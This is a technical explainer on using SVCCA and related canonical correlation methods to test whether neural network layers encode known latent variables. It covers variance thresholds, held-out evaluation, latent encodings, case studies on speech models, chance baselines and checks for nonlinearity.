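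Standardising each latent to variance 1 removes the dependence on units. If there are d uncorrelated latents, each then has 1/d of the total variance, so a 99% threshold drops nothing unless d is at least 100. The threshold can still remove information when latents are correlated. If two standardised latents have a correlation of 0.99, their sum holds 99.5% of the variance and their difference 0.5%, so a 99% threshold removes the difference. If the latents are the positions of two objects that nearly always move together, the difference is their relative position, which might be what the test is meant to examine.

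It is normally safest to standardise the latents and keep all of them. A simulator's values are exact, so they contain no noise for PCA to remove. If PCA doesn't truncate the latents, standardising keeps the computation stable without changing the canonical correlations. Exactly redundant latents are an exception. For example, if three columns of zeros and ones record which of three shapes an image shows, they always add up to 1, so one direction has no variance after centring. That direction must be removed, which reduces the number of latent dimensions in the average from three to two. Human annotations are another possible exception, because small differences between closely related labels may be mostly error.

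### Is low variance a sign of noise?

Using PCA this way assumes that a layer's low-variance directions are mostly noise. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* calls the reduced tables denoised representations. Separately trained networks have similar high-variance principal components, which is some evidence for the assumption. Kornblith and colleagues found about ten shared directions, the same as the number of classes, in the layer before the output of their CIFAR-10 networks.

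Morcos and colleagues found that many directions in a layer kept changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that matched best between an early and a middle stage of training stayed stable afterwards, while the 100 that matched worst continued to vary. These results suggest that a network doesn't need all of its directions, but they support a variance threshold only indirectly, because the directions were sorted by correlation rather than variance. The tutorial describes its cutoffs as heuristics that may not suit every setting, such as networks with saturating nonlinearities, whose outputs level off for large inputs.

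The best evidence against the assumption comes from Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained small fully connected networks to report two independent features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard feature was the parity of four other inputs (whether their sum was odd or even). The networks learned both perfectly, including on new examples, and the output layer computed both from the same preceding layer. To measure how strongly that layer represented a feature, they used linear regression to predict the layer's activations from the feature's value and calculated the share of variance explained.

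*Representation biases*, a follow-up article by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), puts the two shares at over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one. The top two principal components showed two clean clusters, divided by the easy feature alone. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components in one of the networks, it still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature was no better than chance until they kept at least four. Adding more easy features to training pushed the hard feature into later and later components.

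The network used the hard feature to produce its answers. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by shifting the layer's activations along the direction associated with each feature. A shift along the hard feature's direction could reverse the network's answer about that feature for every example, and it affected answers about the easy feature only when it was extremely large. Reversing the answers took a smaller shift for the hard feature than for the easy one, as expected if the hard feature's two values lie closer together in the layer.

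If an SVCCA test on this layer used the two features as latents and kept two components, it would probably find only one of them. A 99% variance threshold is much safer, because the discarded components hold at most 1% of the variance and so can contain at most a fifth of a signal that accounts for 5% of it. A 95% threshold could in principle discard the whole signal. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against keeping a handful of components than against a 99% threshold. But a 99% threshold becomes risky when a layer represents many things and each accounts for a small share of the variance. For example, in transformers that Lampinen and colleagues trained to report eight features of letter sequences, no feature explained much of the variance in the encoder's final layer.

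Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. The networks learned the easy feature first, and its variance kept growing long after that. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Another part comes from the number of ways to compute a nonlinear feature. A network can build parity from different intermediate results, so its activity may reflect those as well as parity. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also measured the variance explained by every pattern of the four relevant inputs. On that measure, the gap disappeared when the network learned the hard feature first but remained large when it learned both together.

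Two networks can compute the same hard feature by different intermediate steps, and the directions for those steps will then match poorly between them. A direction that the networks do not share may therefore look like noise when we compare them, even though each network uses its own version.

A feature's frequency also affects how much variance it explains. Lampinen and colleagues gave networks features that were present in either 50% or 10% of the examples, and the rare features explained less variance than common ones of equal difficulty. Part of this gap arises because a binary variable that is 1 with probability q has variance q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for the common features and 0.09 for the rare ones. Even if a layer's activations shifted by the same distance for both, the rare feature would contribute only 36% as much variance. PCA can therefore easily discard a latent that seldom varies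 in the test data.

The bias toward easy features is common but not universal. Residual networks trained to classify single objects represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour first. On images with three objects, colour was represented more strongly. Small networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly silences neurons during training, had a slight bias toward the hard feature. A latent's difficulty therefore does not reliably predict how many components a test needs.

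Lampinen and colleagues argue that many analyses treat variance as a proxy for importance and so favour high-variance features. In SVCCA this affects only the PCA step, because the correlation step does not depend on how much variance each remaining component has.

### Cutoffs in use

Some implementations keep enough components to explain a set percentage of the variance, while others keep a fixed number. The library documented in Spectre's *Comparator Svcca* keeps 99% of the variance by default but averages only five canonical correlations. If those are the five largest, a layer that contains just five of ten latents can score 1. The Ecco library lets the user choose the number of components and averages over the retained pairs. It reduces both tables to the same number of components, which cannot exceed the number of latents. In a test with ten latents, the layer would therefore keep at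 most ten components, and any latent outside them would be missing.

In *Escaping Plato's Cave*, Yoon, Yue and Kim (2025) compared vision models' embeddings of images with language models' embeddings of captions. They reduced the data to 10 dimensions for SVCCA and to 50 for a separate CCA measure. On both measures, matching captions scored higher than unrelated ones, but correct captions scored almost the same as captions with a single wrong detail, such as the colour of a ball. Keeping so few dimensions could produce this result if fine details have low variance. That is probably not the whole explanation, because two measures that did not reduce the data in this way had the same weakness. Yoon and colleagues point out that the wrong captions shared most of their meaning with the right ones.

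Keeping a fixed percentage of the variance or a fixed number of components can make layers difficult to compare. At 99% of the variance, one layer may keep 50 components and another 400, so the second can fit the latents more closely by chance. With a fixed number, both layers have the same opportunity for chance fits, but 20 components may hold nearly all the variance of one layer and half that of the other. Reporting results at several cutoffs, as Roeder and colleagues did with GPT-2, shows whether a conclusion depends on this choice. For known latents, a sensible report gives the score at several numbers of components, along with the share of variance each number retains, and always uses the number of latents as the score's divisor.

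## How is the test run on known latents, and how are results traced back to them?

In its original form, SVCCA fits its weighted sums and measures their correlations on the same examples. A test on known latents can be stricter. It can fit the sums on some examples, check them on others, and then ask which latents they recover. A workable procedure is:

1. Draw the latents at random over the full range of interest, independently of one another if the simulator allows it, and render one input per draw.
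2. Run the trained network on these inputs without updating it, and record the activations of one layer.
3. Encode the latents as columns of numbers, remove redundant columns and standardise the rest.
4. Divide the examples into a fitting set and a test set, keeping related examples (such as frames of one video) in the same set.
5. On the fitting set, compute the means, the principal axes and the canonical weights. Do this for several numbers of retained components.
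6. Apply the same means, axes and weights to the test set. Correlate the two sums of each canonical pair there, and divide the total by the number of latent dimensions, counting a missing pair as zero.
7. Using the same retained components, fit a linear regression for each latent and compute its R² on the test set.
8. Repeat with new divisions of the data, with networks trained from other random seeds, and with shuffled latents as a chance baseline.

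### Covering the range of the latents

The range of latent values sampled can raise or lower the result. Suppose a neuron encodes a ball's horizontal position with noise whose standard deviation is a tenth of the image's width. If the position is uniform over the full width, the neuron predicts it with an R² of 0.89. If the ball is always in the same quarter of the width, its position varies much less while the noise stays the same, and R² falls to 0.34.

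Testing a latent over a narrow range can also hide a nonlinear relation, because a short piece of a curve is nearly straight. Over a full circle, an angle has a correlation of only 0.78 with its own sine. Between −45° and 45°, the correlation is above 0.999, so a layer that encodes only the sine would look linearly related to the angle.

Drawing the latents independently makes it easier to trace a result to a particular latent. If two latents have a correlation of 0.9, a layer that encodes only the first still predicts the second with an R² of 0.81. If they were independent, that R² would be zero. With annotated data, researchers can rarely draw the latents independently, so it helps to report the correlations among them next to the results.

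### Encoding categories and angles

A categorical latent such as shape needs a one-hot encoding, which has one column per category, with a 1 for the category that applies and 0 elsewhere. Numbering three shapes 1, 2 and 3 would instead test for a direction along which the second shape lies exactly halfway between the other two, but the order and spacing of those numbers are arbitrary. Removing any one of the one-hot columns eliminates the redundancy explained earlier.

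Redundancy can be harder to spot in other encodings. *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?* (Pasad, Chien and colleagues, 2023) describes each word by 45 numbers, the shares of its occurrences that carry each part-of-speech tag. For example, "light" is a noun 52% of the time, an adjective 41%, a proper noun 5% and a verb 2%. The shares always add up to 1, so the 45 columns have at most 44 independent dimensions. Such redundancy shows up as a singular value of zero in the standardised latent table, which means that some column is a weighted sum of the others.

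An angle needs two columns, its cosine and its sine. The raw angle jumps from 359° to 0° between two nearly identical images, and a weighted sum of activations that vary smoothly with direction cannot reproduce that jump. If θ is uniform over the circle and a layer encodes cos θ and sin θ exactly, a linear fit from those two values to θ has an R² of only 6/π², or about 0.61. For symmetric objects, the columns must also account for orientations that look identical. A plain square looks the same after a quarter turn, so its columns should be cos 4θ and sin 4θ.

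These encodings give some latents more columns than others, so those latents count more in the average. Suppose the latents are shape (one of ten), horizontal position and vertical position. Shape takes up nine dimensions, and the two positions take up one each. A layer that encodes shape perfectly and nothing about position scores 9/11, or 0.82, although it misses two of the three latents. Running the correlation step separately on each latent's columns avoids this, and the average over the three latents is then 0.33.

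It is best to choose how to encode the latents before computing any scores, because trying angles, logarithms and squares and keeping whichever correlates best makes a linear relation look more likely than it is.

### Fitting and testing on separate examples

Let V be the principal axes from the fitting set, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the weights of canonical pair i on the layer's components and on the latents. For a test example with activations h and latents z, the two sums are

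uᵢ = (h − h̄)ᵀVaᵢ and vᵢ = (z − z̄)ᵀbᵢ,

where h̄ and z̄ are the means from the fitting set. The held-out canonical correlation is the ordinary correlation between uᵢ and vᵢ over the test examples. Running CCA afresh on the test set would defeat the purpose, because it would choose new weights to suit those examples. Code that takes two tables and returns only correlations is therefore not enough, since this calculation needs the weights.

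The held-out correlations no longer have to decrease from one pair to the next, and some can be negative. A negative value means the relation found in the fitting set has reversed in the test set. Averaging absolute values would hide this reversal and raise the average.

A random split makes the test too easy if examples come in related groups. Two successive frames of a video are almost copies, so putting one in the training set and the other in the test set lets the fit succeed by memorising. *Reproducible macroscopic dynamics in a closed-loop human-AI learning system* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) split tutoring-platform records by learner, so that each of the 297,915 learners appeared in only one set. *SPIRE* (Soroushmojdehi, Javadzadeh and colleagues, 2025) split simulated brain recordings by trial, keeping each trial whole.

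If the analysis has settings to tune, such as the number of components, a third set of data is needed to choose them. Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022), in *Comparative Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, compared the layers of speech models with phone and word labels. They fitted the weights on 80% of each sample, chose two regularisation constants on another 10% and computed the score on the remaining 10%. They drew three samples and made three different splits of each, so every score they report is an average over nine splits.

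In their earlier *Layer-Wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model*, Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021) fitted and scored on the same data, and the 2022 article notes that the trends across layers look similar either way. In the doctoral thesis *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, Pasad (2025) also found consistent trends with and without the split and suggests that the extra computation may be unnecessary. A footnote limits this to the trends, not the absolute values. Skipping the split may therefore be reasonable for ranking the layers of one network, but the claim that a layer is linear in the latents depends on the absolute value, so it needs held-out data.

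One can average correlations and R² values over repeated runs, but not canonical weights, because the sign of each canonical pair is arbitrary and the weights from two equally good fits may cancel.

### Why the score names no latent

CCA is invariant to invertible linear maps, so replacing z₁ and z₂ with their sum and difference leaves the score unchanged. The score therefore depends on how well the layer recovers the space the latents span, not on which individual latents it recovers.

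The two-neuron layer worked through earlier, with h₁ = z₁ + z₂ and h₂ = z₁ − z₂ + √2·e, has canonical correlations of 1 and 0.71. So does a layer with the neurons z₁ and z₂ + e, although the two layers hold different information:

| Layer | SVCCA score | R² for z₁ | R² for z₂ | R² for z₁ + z₂ | R² for z₁ − z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ + √2·e | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
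| z₁ and z₂ + e | 0.85 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If z₁ is a ball's position and z₂ its brightness, only the second layer gives the position exactly. The average R² over the two latents is 0.75 for both layers, so it doesn't distinguish them either.

### From canonical pairs to latents

Three quantities connect the results to individual latents. The canonical weights bᵢ are the amounts of each latent in the weighted sum that forms the latent side of a pair. The loadings are the correlations between that sum and each latent. The R² for each latent, from step 7, measures how well the whole layer predicts it.

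If CCA keeps all d latent dimensions, the sums v₁, …, v_d are uncorrelated and together contain everything in the latents. After standardisation, latent j is therefore ℓ₁ⱼv₁ + … + ℓ_dⱼv_d, where ℓᵢⱼ is its loading on pair i. The layer predicts vᵢ with an R² of ρᵢ², and its predictions of different sums are uncorrelated, so

R²ⱼ = ρ₁²ℓ₁ⱼ² + … + ρ_d²ℓ_dⱼ².

This holds exactly on the fitting set and approximately on new data. For the two-neuron layer, the terms are:

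| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation | 1 | 0.71 |
| Weights on z₁ and z₂ | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| Loadings of z₁ and z₂ | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| Weights on h₁ and h₂ | 0.71, 0 | 0, 0.5 |

Each latent has a squared loading of 1/2 on both pairs, so its R² is 1 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.75. The best linear predictions are h₁/2 + h₂/4 for z₁ and h₁/2 − h₂/4 for z₂, and when one is too high, the other is too low by the same amount. These errors cancel in the sum, so the layer recovers z₁ + z₂ perfectly, but it accounts for only half the variance of z₁ − z₂. The canonical pairs show this difference, while the two R² values alone could easily suggest that the layer has a moderately noisy copy of each latent.

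Weights and loadings coincide in this table because the latents are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but they can differ sharply when latents are correlated. Suppose z₁ and z₂ have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and a layer contains only z₁ − 0.9·z₂, the part of z₁ that z₂ does not predict. The canonical weights are in the ratio 1 to −0.9, which makes z₂ look almost as important as z₁. But the loadings are 0.44 for z₁ and 0 for z₂, and the layer predicts z₁ with an R² of 0.19 and z₂ not at all. If the layer instead contains only z₁, the weights are 1 and 0, while the loadings are 1 and 0.9. Weights are therefore the right quantity for reconstructing the direction, while loadings better describe which latents it correlates with.

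Multiplying V by aᵢ turns the weights on principal components into weights on neurons, which can be used to compute uᵢ for any new input. But if several neurons are nearly copies of each other, their weights may also be a poor guide to which ones carry the signal. The correlation between uᵢ and each neuron is a more stable guide.

### When canonical correlations are nearly equal

Individual canonical directions are meaningful only if their correlations are clearly different. Suppose a layer linearly encodes two uncorrelated latents, z₁ and z₂, perfectly. Both canonical correlations are then 1, and the canonical directions could correspond to z₁ and z₂, to (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, or to any other rotation. These choices all attain the same maximum, so which one the computer returns depends on sampling noise or rounding. The individual directions may therefore carry no information even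 when a layer recovers the latents very well.

Nearly equal canonical correlations are almost as bad as equal ones. If a whitened cross-covariance matrix has 0.90 and 0.89 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, a sampling error of 0.01 in both off-diagonal entries changes the canonical correlations only to about 0.906 and 0.884, but it rotates the directions by 32°. If the diagonal entries are 1 and 0.71, as in the two-neuron example, the same error rotates the directions by only 2°. In general, the rotation grows with the size of the error relative to the gap between the correlations.

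Treating tied directions as a group solves this problem, because a latent's R² and the sum of its squared loadings over the tied pairs do not change when those pairs rotate among themselves. Ties can be found by refitting on several random subsets of the data. Loadings that vary widely between subsets while the correlations stay the same indicate a tie.

### Speech models and their labels

The most systematic tests of this kind have used speech models trained on unlabelled recordings, with the phone (a single speech sound) or the word as the known variable. Pasad, Shi and Livescu examined eleven such models. For each layer, they averaged the activations over a segment of speech and compared the result with a one-hot label, using projection-weighted CCA rather than SVCCA. They used about 7,000 segments for 39 phones and another 7,000 for 500 words. With only about 14 examples per word, the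 absolute word scores may be somewhat unreliable.

The layers with the most phone and word information depended on the training task. In wav2vec 2.0, which learns to identify hidden stretches of its own low-level features, this information peaked in the middle layers and dropped near the top. In HuBERT, which learns to predict categories derived from one of its intermediate layers, the information lay closer to the top.

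Pasad and colleagues then tested whether these scores predicted task performance. They trained small models on single frozen layers of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT for five tasks, including speech recognition and intent classification. Over ten combinations of task and model, the rank correlation between a layer's word score and its task performance averaged 0.90. The average was only 0.66 for the natural alternative, the weights a task model learns to give each layer. For the tasks that depend on meaning, the best layer was always among the three with the highest word scores.

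Two late layers of the large wav2vec 2.0 model were exceptions. They had phone scores of about 0.6, yet speech recognisers trained on them failed to converge. Rank correlations also show only that the score puts layers in a useful order, not that a score of 0.6 means the same thing in two different models.

Pasad extended the comparison to include SVCCA itself, with variance thresholds of 99%, 90%, 70% and 50%. The other variants were plain CCA averaged over all pairs, plain CCA averaged over the leading pairs, the first canonical correlation alone, and projection-weighted CCA. On six models, nearly all the variants gave similar trends across layers. The exception was the first correlation alone, which was high in every layer for both phones and words.

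This happens because the labels are one-hot. The first correlation is high if the layer can predict any one weighted sum of the label columns, and the column for a single phone is such a sum. If a layer separates one phone from the other 38 and contains nothing else about phones, its first correlation is 1, but the mean over all 38 possible pairs is 1/38, or about 0.03. The first correlation did follow the other measures when Pasad compared layers with continuous descriptions of word meaning, so the problem comes more from the labels than from the models. For a categorical latent, only an average over all pairs shows whether the layer distinguishes all the categories.

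The thesis also describes two layers that have similar scores but differ in how easily a simple method can use them. The base versions of wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, a related model, had similar word scores, but WavLM did far better when the task was to decide whether two recordings contained the same word by directly comparing their average activations. CCA learns which directions to use and rescales them, whereas a direct comparison uses the activations as they are.

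An intervention based on the scores gave further support. The last layers of wav2vec 2.0 scored poorly for phones and words, which suggested they were a bad starting point for speech recognition. Pasad reports that resetting the top three layers to random values before training on ten minutes of transcribed speech lowered the word error rate from 49.0% to 44.1%. With ten hours of speech, resetting a single layer worked best, and the error rate fell only from 11.3% to 10.9%.

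### Comparing with a tagger instead of the labels

*Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018) used SVCCA with the usual 99% threshold, but compared a language model with other networks instead of with known latents. Saphra and Lopez trained a two-layer recurrent language model on more than 227 million words of Wikipedia text. They also trained separate recurrent taggers, each predicting one property of the next word, either its part of speech, its semantic category, or the article it came from (a proxy for topic). After each of 50 passes through the data, they compared the language model's layers with the corresponding layers of the fully trained taggers.

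In the recurrent layers, similarity was highest for the coarse part-of-speech tagger, lower for the semantic taggers, and lowest for topic, where it also took longest to stabilise. The researchers concluded that the model learns parts of speech early and continues to acquire topic information later.

This design lets the comparison use any text, because only the taggers' training data need labels. Saphra and Lopez also tried training classifiers directly on the language model's layers. The accuracy of these classifiers hardly changed as the language model improved during training, so Saphra and Lopez judged them unsuitable for studying how learning proceeds.

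However, this design is a weak test against ground truth. The tagger's layer is only a stand-in for the property, and the taggers predicted the next word's coarse part of speech correctly just 50% of the time and the topic 36% of the time. Their layers also contain much besides the tag. Seventeen parts of speech need at most 16 linear dimensions, but the average also includes any further directions that survive the 99% threshold. In one control, two language models with different starting weights reached a similarity of only about 0.64. In another, taggers trained on randomly shuffled tags still had some similarity to the language model, and for topic they had more than the real tagger did. A low topic score therefore doesn't show that the layer lacks topic information. Comparing the layer directly with one-hot labels would address that question, but it requires labelled text.

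### Simulated signals and a constructed state

SPIRE is a neural network that takes recordings from several brain regions and separates activity the regions share from activity private to each one. To test it, Soroushmojdehi and colleagues simulated recordings with three shared latents and three private ones per region, so they knew what each part of the representation should contain. Their main score was the held-out R² of a nonlinear regression based on many decision trees, not SVCCA or any other form of CCA. They used CCA to align the recovered signals with the true ones in plots, and also in a supplementary analysis.

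Decision trees suit the paper's question of whether the information was present in the right part of the network. They cannot show that the relation is linear, because they can also recover a latent from a curved function of it. Plots made after CCA alignment need similar care, because CCA finds the linear combinations that correlate best with the true latents.

Their way of tracing information would work equally well with linear regressions. They predicted the shared and private latents from both the shared and private parts of the representation, which gives four scores. In the hardest simulation, the shared part predicted the shared latents with an R² of 0.54 and the private ones with about 0.12. The private part predicted the private latents with an R² of 0.55 and the shared ones with about 0.28. The separation was therefore only partial, which could not have been seen from the shared-to-shared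 and private-to-private scores alone. In the simplest simulation, where the signals were approximately linear in the latents, the linear method DLAG recovered both groups better than SPIRE did, with scores of 0.89 and 0.83 against 0.72 and 0.64.

Wu, Fang and colleagues defined the known state themselves, as two numbers calculated by fixed formulas from each learner's history on the tutoring platform. Response order measures whether recent answers were better or worse than expected, and exposure alignment measures whether the learner worked on topics that had caused them trouble. They then trained a recurrent network on the event records and compared its 320 hidden units with the two numbers.

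They fitted a 64-component PCA and a two-component CCA on up to 300,000 examples from the training learners and applied both unchanged to other learners. The methods section does not specify whether the CCA used the principal components or the full set of standardised activations, so this was either SVCCA or plain CCA. The averages over six training seeds were:

| Training objective | First canonical correlation | Second canonical correlation |
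|---|---|---|
| Future events and the state itself | 0.991 | 0.900 |
| Future events only | 0.930 | 0.817 |
| Accuracy on the next questions only | 0.870 | 0.810 |

The first row is unsurprising, because that network learned to predict the two numbers directly. The other two networks never received them as targets and still represented both in a largely linear form. The second correlation is more informative than the first, because a network that tracked only one combination of the state's two numbers could have a high first correlation and a second near zero.

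Unlike the canonical correlations, the first network's predictions of the state show which number it represents better. Those predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with exposure alignment and 0.88 with response order, so the first canonical direction is probably mostly exposure alignment. Learners with long histories dominated the 0.88 figure. When Wu and colleagues weighted every learner equally, instead of every recorded interval, it fell to 0.70, while the correlation with exposure alignment stayed at 0.99.

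As a further control, Wu and colleagues tested whether a network could estimate the state accurately without capturing how it changes. They trained another network on histories in shuffled order and tested it on histories in the correct order. Its estimates of response order and exposure alignment still correlated with the true values at 0.80 and 0.94. But the changes in state implied by its successive estimates correlated with the real changes at −0.42, compared with 0.69 for the network trained on ordered histories.

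## How high must the score be to count as evidence?

No single cutoff works for every test. A correlation of 0.4 may be strong evidence or the result of chance, depending on the number of examples and components. The score must also be higher than the raw input or an untrained network would give, and even then the underlying relation may be nonlinear.

### Correlation by chance

Suppose a layer keeps p components after PCA, and a normally distributed latent is completely unrelated to them. A regression over n examples will still find a weighted sum of the components that correlates with the latent. After centring, the latent's n values form a vector in a space of n − 1 dimensions, and the components span p of those dimensions. The vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so on average a share p/(n − 1) of its squared length lies within the components' subspace. That share is the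 R² of the regression:

expected in-sample R² = p/(n − 1).

With 100 components and 1,000 examples, the average R² for unrelated data is 0.10, a correlation of about 0.32. With 200 examples, it is 0.50, a correlation of about 0.71. Individual results stay close to these averages. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, give the exact distribution of the squared correlations between unrelated normal data. For a single latent, it is a beta distribution, which implies a standard deviation of only 0.013 for R² with 1,000 examples.

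With q unrelated latents, the mean squared canonical correlation is still p/(n − 1) on average. The largest correlation is higher, because CCA can now choose the best combination of latents as well as the best combination of components. If n, p and q are all large, the largest squared correlation is close to

(√(a(1 − b)) + √(b(1 − a)))², where a = p/n and b = q/n.

Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2023), in *High-dimensional canonical correlation analysis*, credit this result to Wachter and Johnstone. Replacing the plus sign with a minus gives the smallest squared correlation. For 100 components, 10 latents and 1,000 examples, the ten correlations range from about 0.22 to 0.41, and the SVCCA score is about 0.31, even though the layer contains no information about any latent. The formula is a large-sample limit, so the largest correlation in a particular dataset can be slightly higher than the formula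 gives.

For ten unrelated latents, the largest correlation to expect is:

| Components kept | 500 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.23 |

The same theory explains the mean correlations between random tables in the MNIST tutorial described earlier. For 10,000 examples, averaging over Wachter's distribution gives 0.19 for two tables with 500 columns each and 0.04 for two with 20, the same values the tutorial reports.

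Once p + q exceeds n − 1, some of the correlations equal exactly 1. Two planes through the same point in three-dimensional space must share at least a line. Similarly, subspaces of p and q dimensions inside a space of n − 1 dimensions must share at least p + q − (n − 1) dimensions. With 195 components, 10 latents and 200 examples, at least 195 + 10 − 199 = 6 of the ten correlations are 1 whatever the network has learned, so the score is at least 0.6.

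These formulas all assume independent examples. Bykhovskaya and Gorin note that this assumption can be relaxed only slightly. If 10,000 video frames come from 100 clips in which almost nothing moves, they count as only about 100 examples in the fit, and 100 components can then match any latent almost perfectly.

### What fitting does to a real correlation

Chance also inflates correlations that are real. Suppose one pair of weighted sums has a true correlation ρ and everything else in the two datasets is unrelated. If ρ is large enough to stand out, the largest squared sample correlation approaches

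(ρ²(1 − a) + a)(ρ²(1 − b) + b)/ρ²,

which Bykhovskaya and Gorin show is always greater than ρ². With 100 components, 10 latents and 1,000 examples, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.58, and one of 0.9 as 0.91. A true correlation below about 0.18 doesn't stand out at all, because the largest sample correlation is then no higher than it would be for unrelated data.

The fitted directions are also inaccurate. Their main result gives the angle between each estimated weighted sum and the true one. When the true correlation is 0.5, the weighted sum of the latents is off by about 12° and that of the layer by about 29°. The layer's error is larger because it has ten times as many weights to estimate.

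Measuring the correlation on new examples removes the inflation but makes the estimate too low, because imperfect weights predict less well than the true ones. In *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024) simulated pairs of datasets with a known correlation. In-sample estimates were too high, and cross-validated estimates were too low by a similar amount. Both errors depended mainly on the number of examples per variable, counting the variables of both datasets.

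The table shows the same effect for a regression on 100 normally distributed components, both when the latent is unrelated to the layer and when the true R² is 0.81.

| Examples in the fit | Unrelated, in-sample R² | Unrelated, held-out R² | Related, in-sample R² | Related, held-out R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.50 | −1.03 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

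Held-out R² is negative when the fitted regression predicts worse than the latent's mean would. A held-out correlation would then be close to zero, since it doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions. For the related latent, the true value lies between the two estimates, so a wide gap between them is a sign of too few examples.

Helmer and colleagues also compared brain scans with behavioural measures in two large studies. About 1,000 people were too few for stable weights, while 20,000 were enough. Brain data are noisy and the correlations in them are weak, so these sample sizes don't apply to neural networks. Someone with a simulator can usually render more images until the in-sample and held-out scores agree.

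### Baselines

Held-out evaluation rules out a chance fit to particular examples and can clearly expose a spurious result. For example, *Static and dynamic fMRI-derived functional connectomes represent largely similar information* uses partial least squares, a relative of CCA that maximises covariance, and reports correlations between brain and behaviour of about 0.15 to 0.20 on the training sample but 0 to 0.05 on the test sample.

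Shuffling the rows of the latent table and repeating the fit and scoring shows what scores the procedure gives when the representation and the latents are unrelated. Each row stays intact, so the latents remain correlated with one another as before. If none of 999 shuffles reaches the real score, the probability of a score that high by chance is about 1 in 1,000. This test does not assume that the data are normally distributed.

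For video or other grouped data, giving each clip the latents of another clip is better than shuffling single frames. This also tests the split, because the held-out score with shuffled latents stays high if frames from the same clip are in both the fitting and test sets.

With many examples, even a weak correlation can pass a shuffle test. *Comparing the stability and reproducibility of brain-behavior relationships* examined brain scans and behaviour in more than 9,000 children. For one behavioural scale, the leading CCA value was only 0.13 but was significant at p < 0.001, and the weights behind it were not consistently stable or reproducible. The test ruled out a correlation of zero, which is much weaker than showing that a layer is linearly related to its latents.

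Scoring an untrained network with the same architecture shows how much of the trained network's score requires no learning. A wide layer with random weights computes hundreds of nonlinear functions of the image, and a linear combination of them may approximate a latent well. Held-out evaluation and shuffling can't detect this, because the relation is real and holds for new images. Only the difference between the trained and untrained networks' scores is evidence about training. Both scores should be computed with the same examples and the same number of components.

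The raw input is a baseline for the same reason, and it can score well. If the ball from the first section is on a black background and always fully inside the image, the sum of all pixel values is proportional to its brightness s, so brightness is an exact linear function of the pixels. If we weight each pixel value by the pixel's horizontal position, measured from the centre of the image, the sum is proportional to s·p, where p is the ball's position measured the same way. When brightness is constant, position is therefore also an exact linear function of the pixels, even though the image is a very nonlinear function of position.

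If brightness s varies independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best linear prediction of position from the pixels still has an R² of (mean of s)²/(mean of s²) = 0.25/0.333 = 0.75. The canonical correlations between the pixels and the two latents are then 1 and 0.87, which gives a score of 0.93 if PCA discards none of the relevant directions. A network layer that scored 0.93 on this dataset would make the latents no more linearly accessible than they already were in the pixels.

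Testing a theory about why a network recovers the latents requires another kind of baseline, a network to which the theory doesn't apply. Willetts and Paige (2021) compared three kinds of variational autoencoder in *I Don't Need u*. The first receives labels during training and, under certain conditions, provably learns the same representation each time, up to a linear map or a more restricted transformation. The second learns clusters instead of using labels, and the third does neither.

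One study trained 480 models on three image datasets and measured how well retrained copies matched. For the linear comparison, it fitted a CCA alignment on half the test images and scored it on both halves. The models that didn't use labels scored about as high as those that did. On synthetic data with five known latents, the clustering model, which didn't use labels, also recovered the latents at least as well as the model with labels. The comparison suggests that labels were not necessary for a high score, although a high score from the model with labels would have looked like support for the theory if it had been the only model tested.

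### A high correlation is not a straight line

A layer can score above every baseline and still encode a latent nonlinearly. If z is uniform between 0 and 1, its correlation with z² is 0.97. A layer that contains only z² would score 0.97, the same as a layer that contains z plus random noise with about a quarter of z's standard deviation. For a normally distributed z with mean 0, the correlation is 0 between z and z², and 0.77 between z and z³, although z and z³ determine each other exactly.

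A plot of the residuals (the true values minus the predictions) can distinguish a curve from noise. In the first example, the best linear prediction of z from z² is 0.19 + 0.94·z². This is too high by 0.19 at z = 0 and by 0.13 at z = 1, and too low by about 0.08 in the middle. The residuals therefore form an arch, while those of the noisy layer scatter around zero over most of the range. The horizontal axis should show the prediction rather than the true latent. Noise pulls the predictions towards the mean, so residuals plotted against the true latent slope upwards even when the relation is linear apart from noise.

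Residual plots are harder to read when latents interact. In the ball example, the linear prediction of position from the pixels is proportional to s·p, so it puts dim balls too close to the centre and bright ones too far from it. These errors cancel in a plot of the average residual against brightness, and a plot against position slopes upwards, just as it would with noise. If position is uniformly distributed, a plot against the prediction is curved, but it doesn't show that brightness is the cause. A flexible nonlinear probe could reach an R² of 1, where the linear one stops at 0.75, because dividing the distance-weighted sum of the pixels by their plain sum gives the position exactly.

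Comparing a linear and a nonlinear probe on held-out data is therefore the more general check. For the two layers with a correlation of 0.97, both probes would have an R² of about 0.94 on the noisy layer. On the layer with z², the linear probe would still have about 0.94, but the nonlinear probe would have 1. If both scores are low, the information is probably missing or very noisy.

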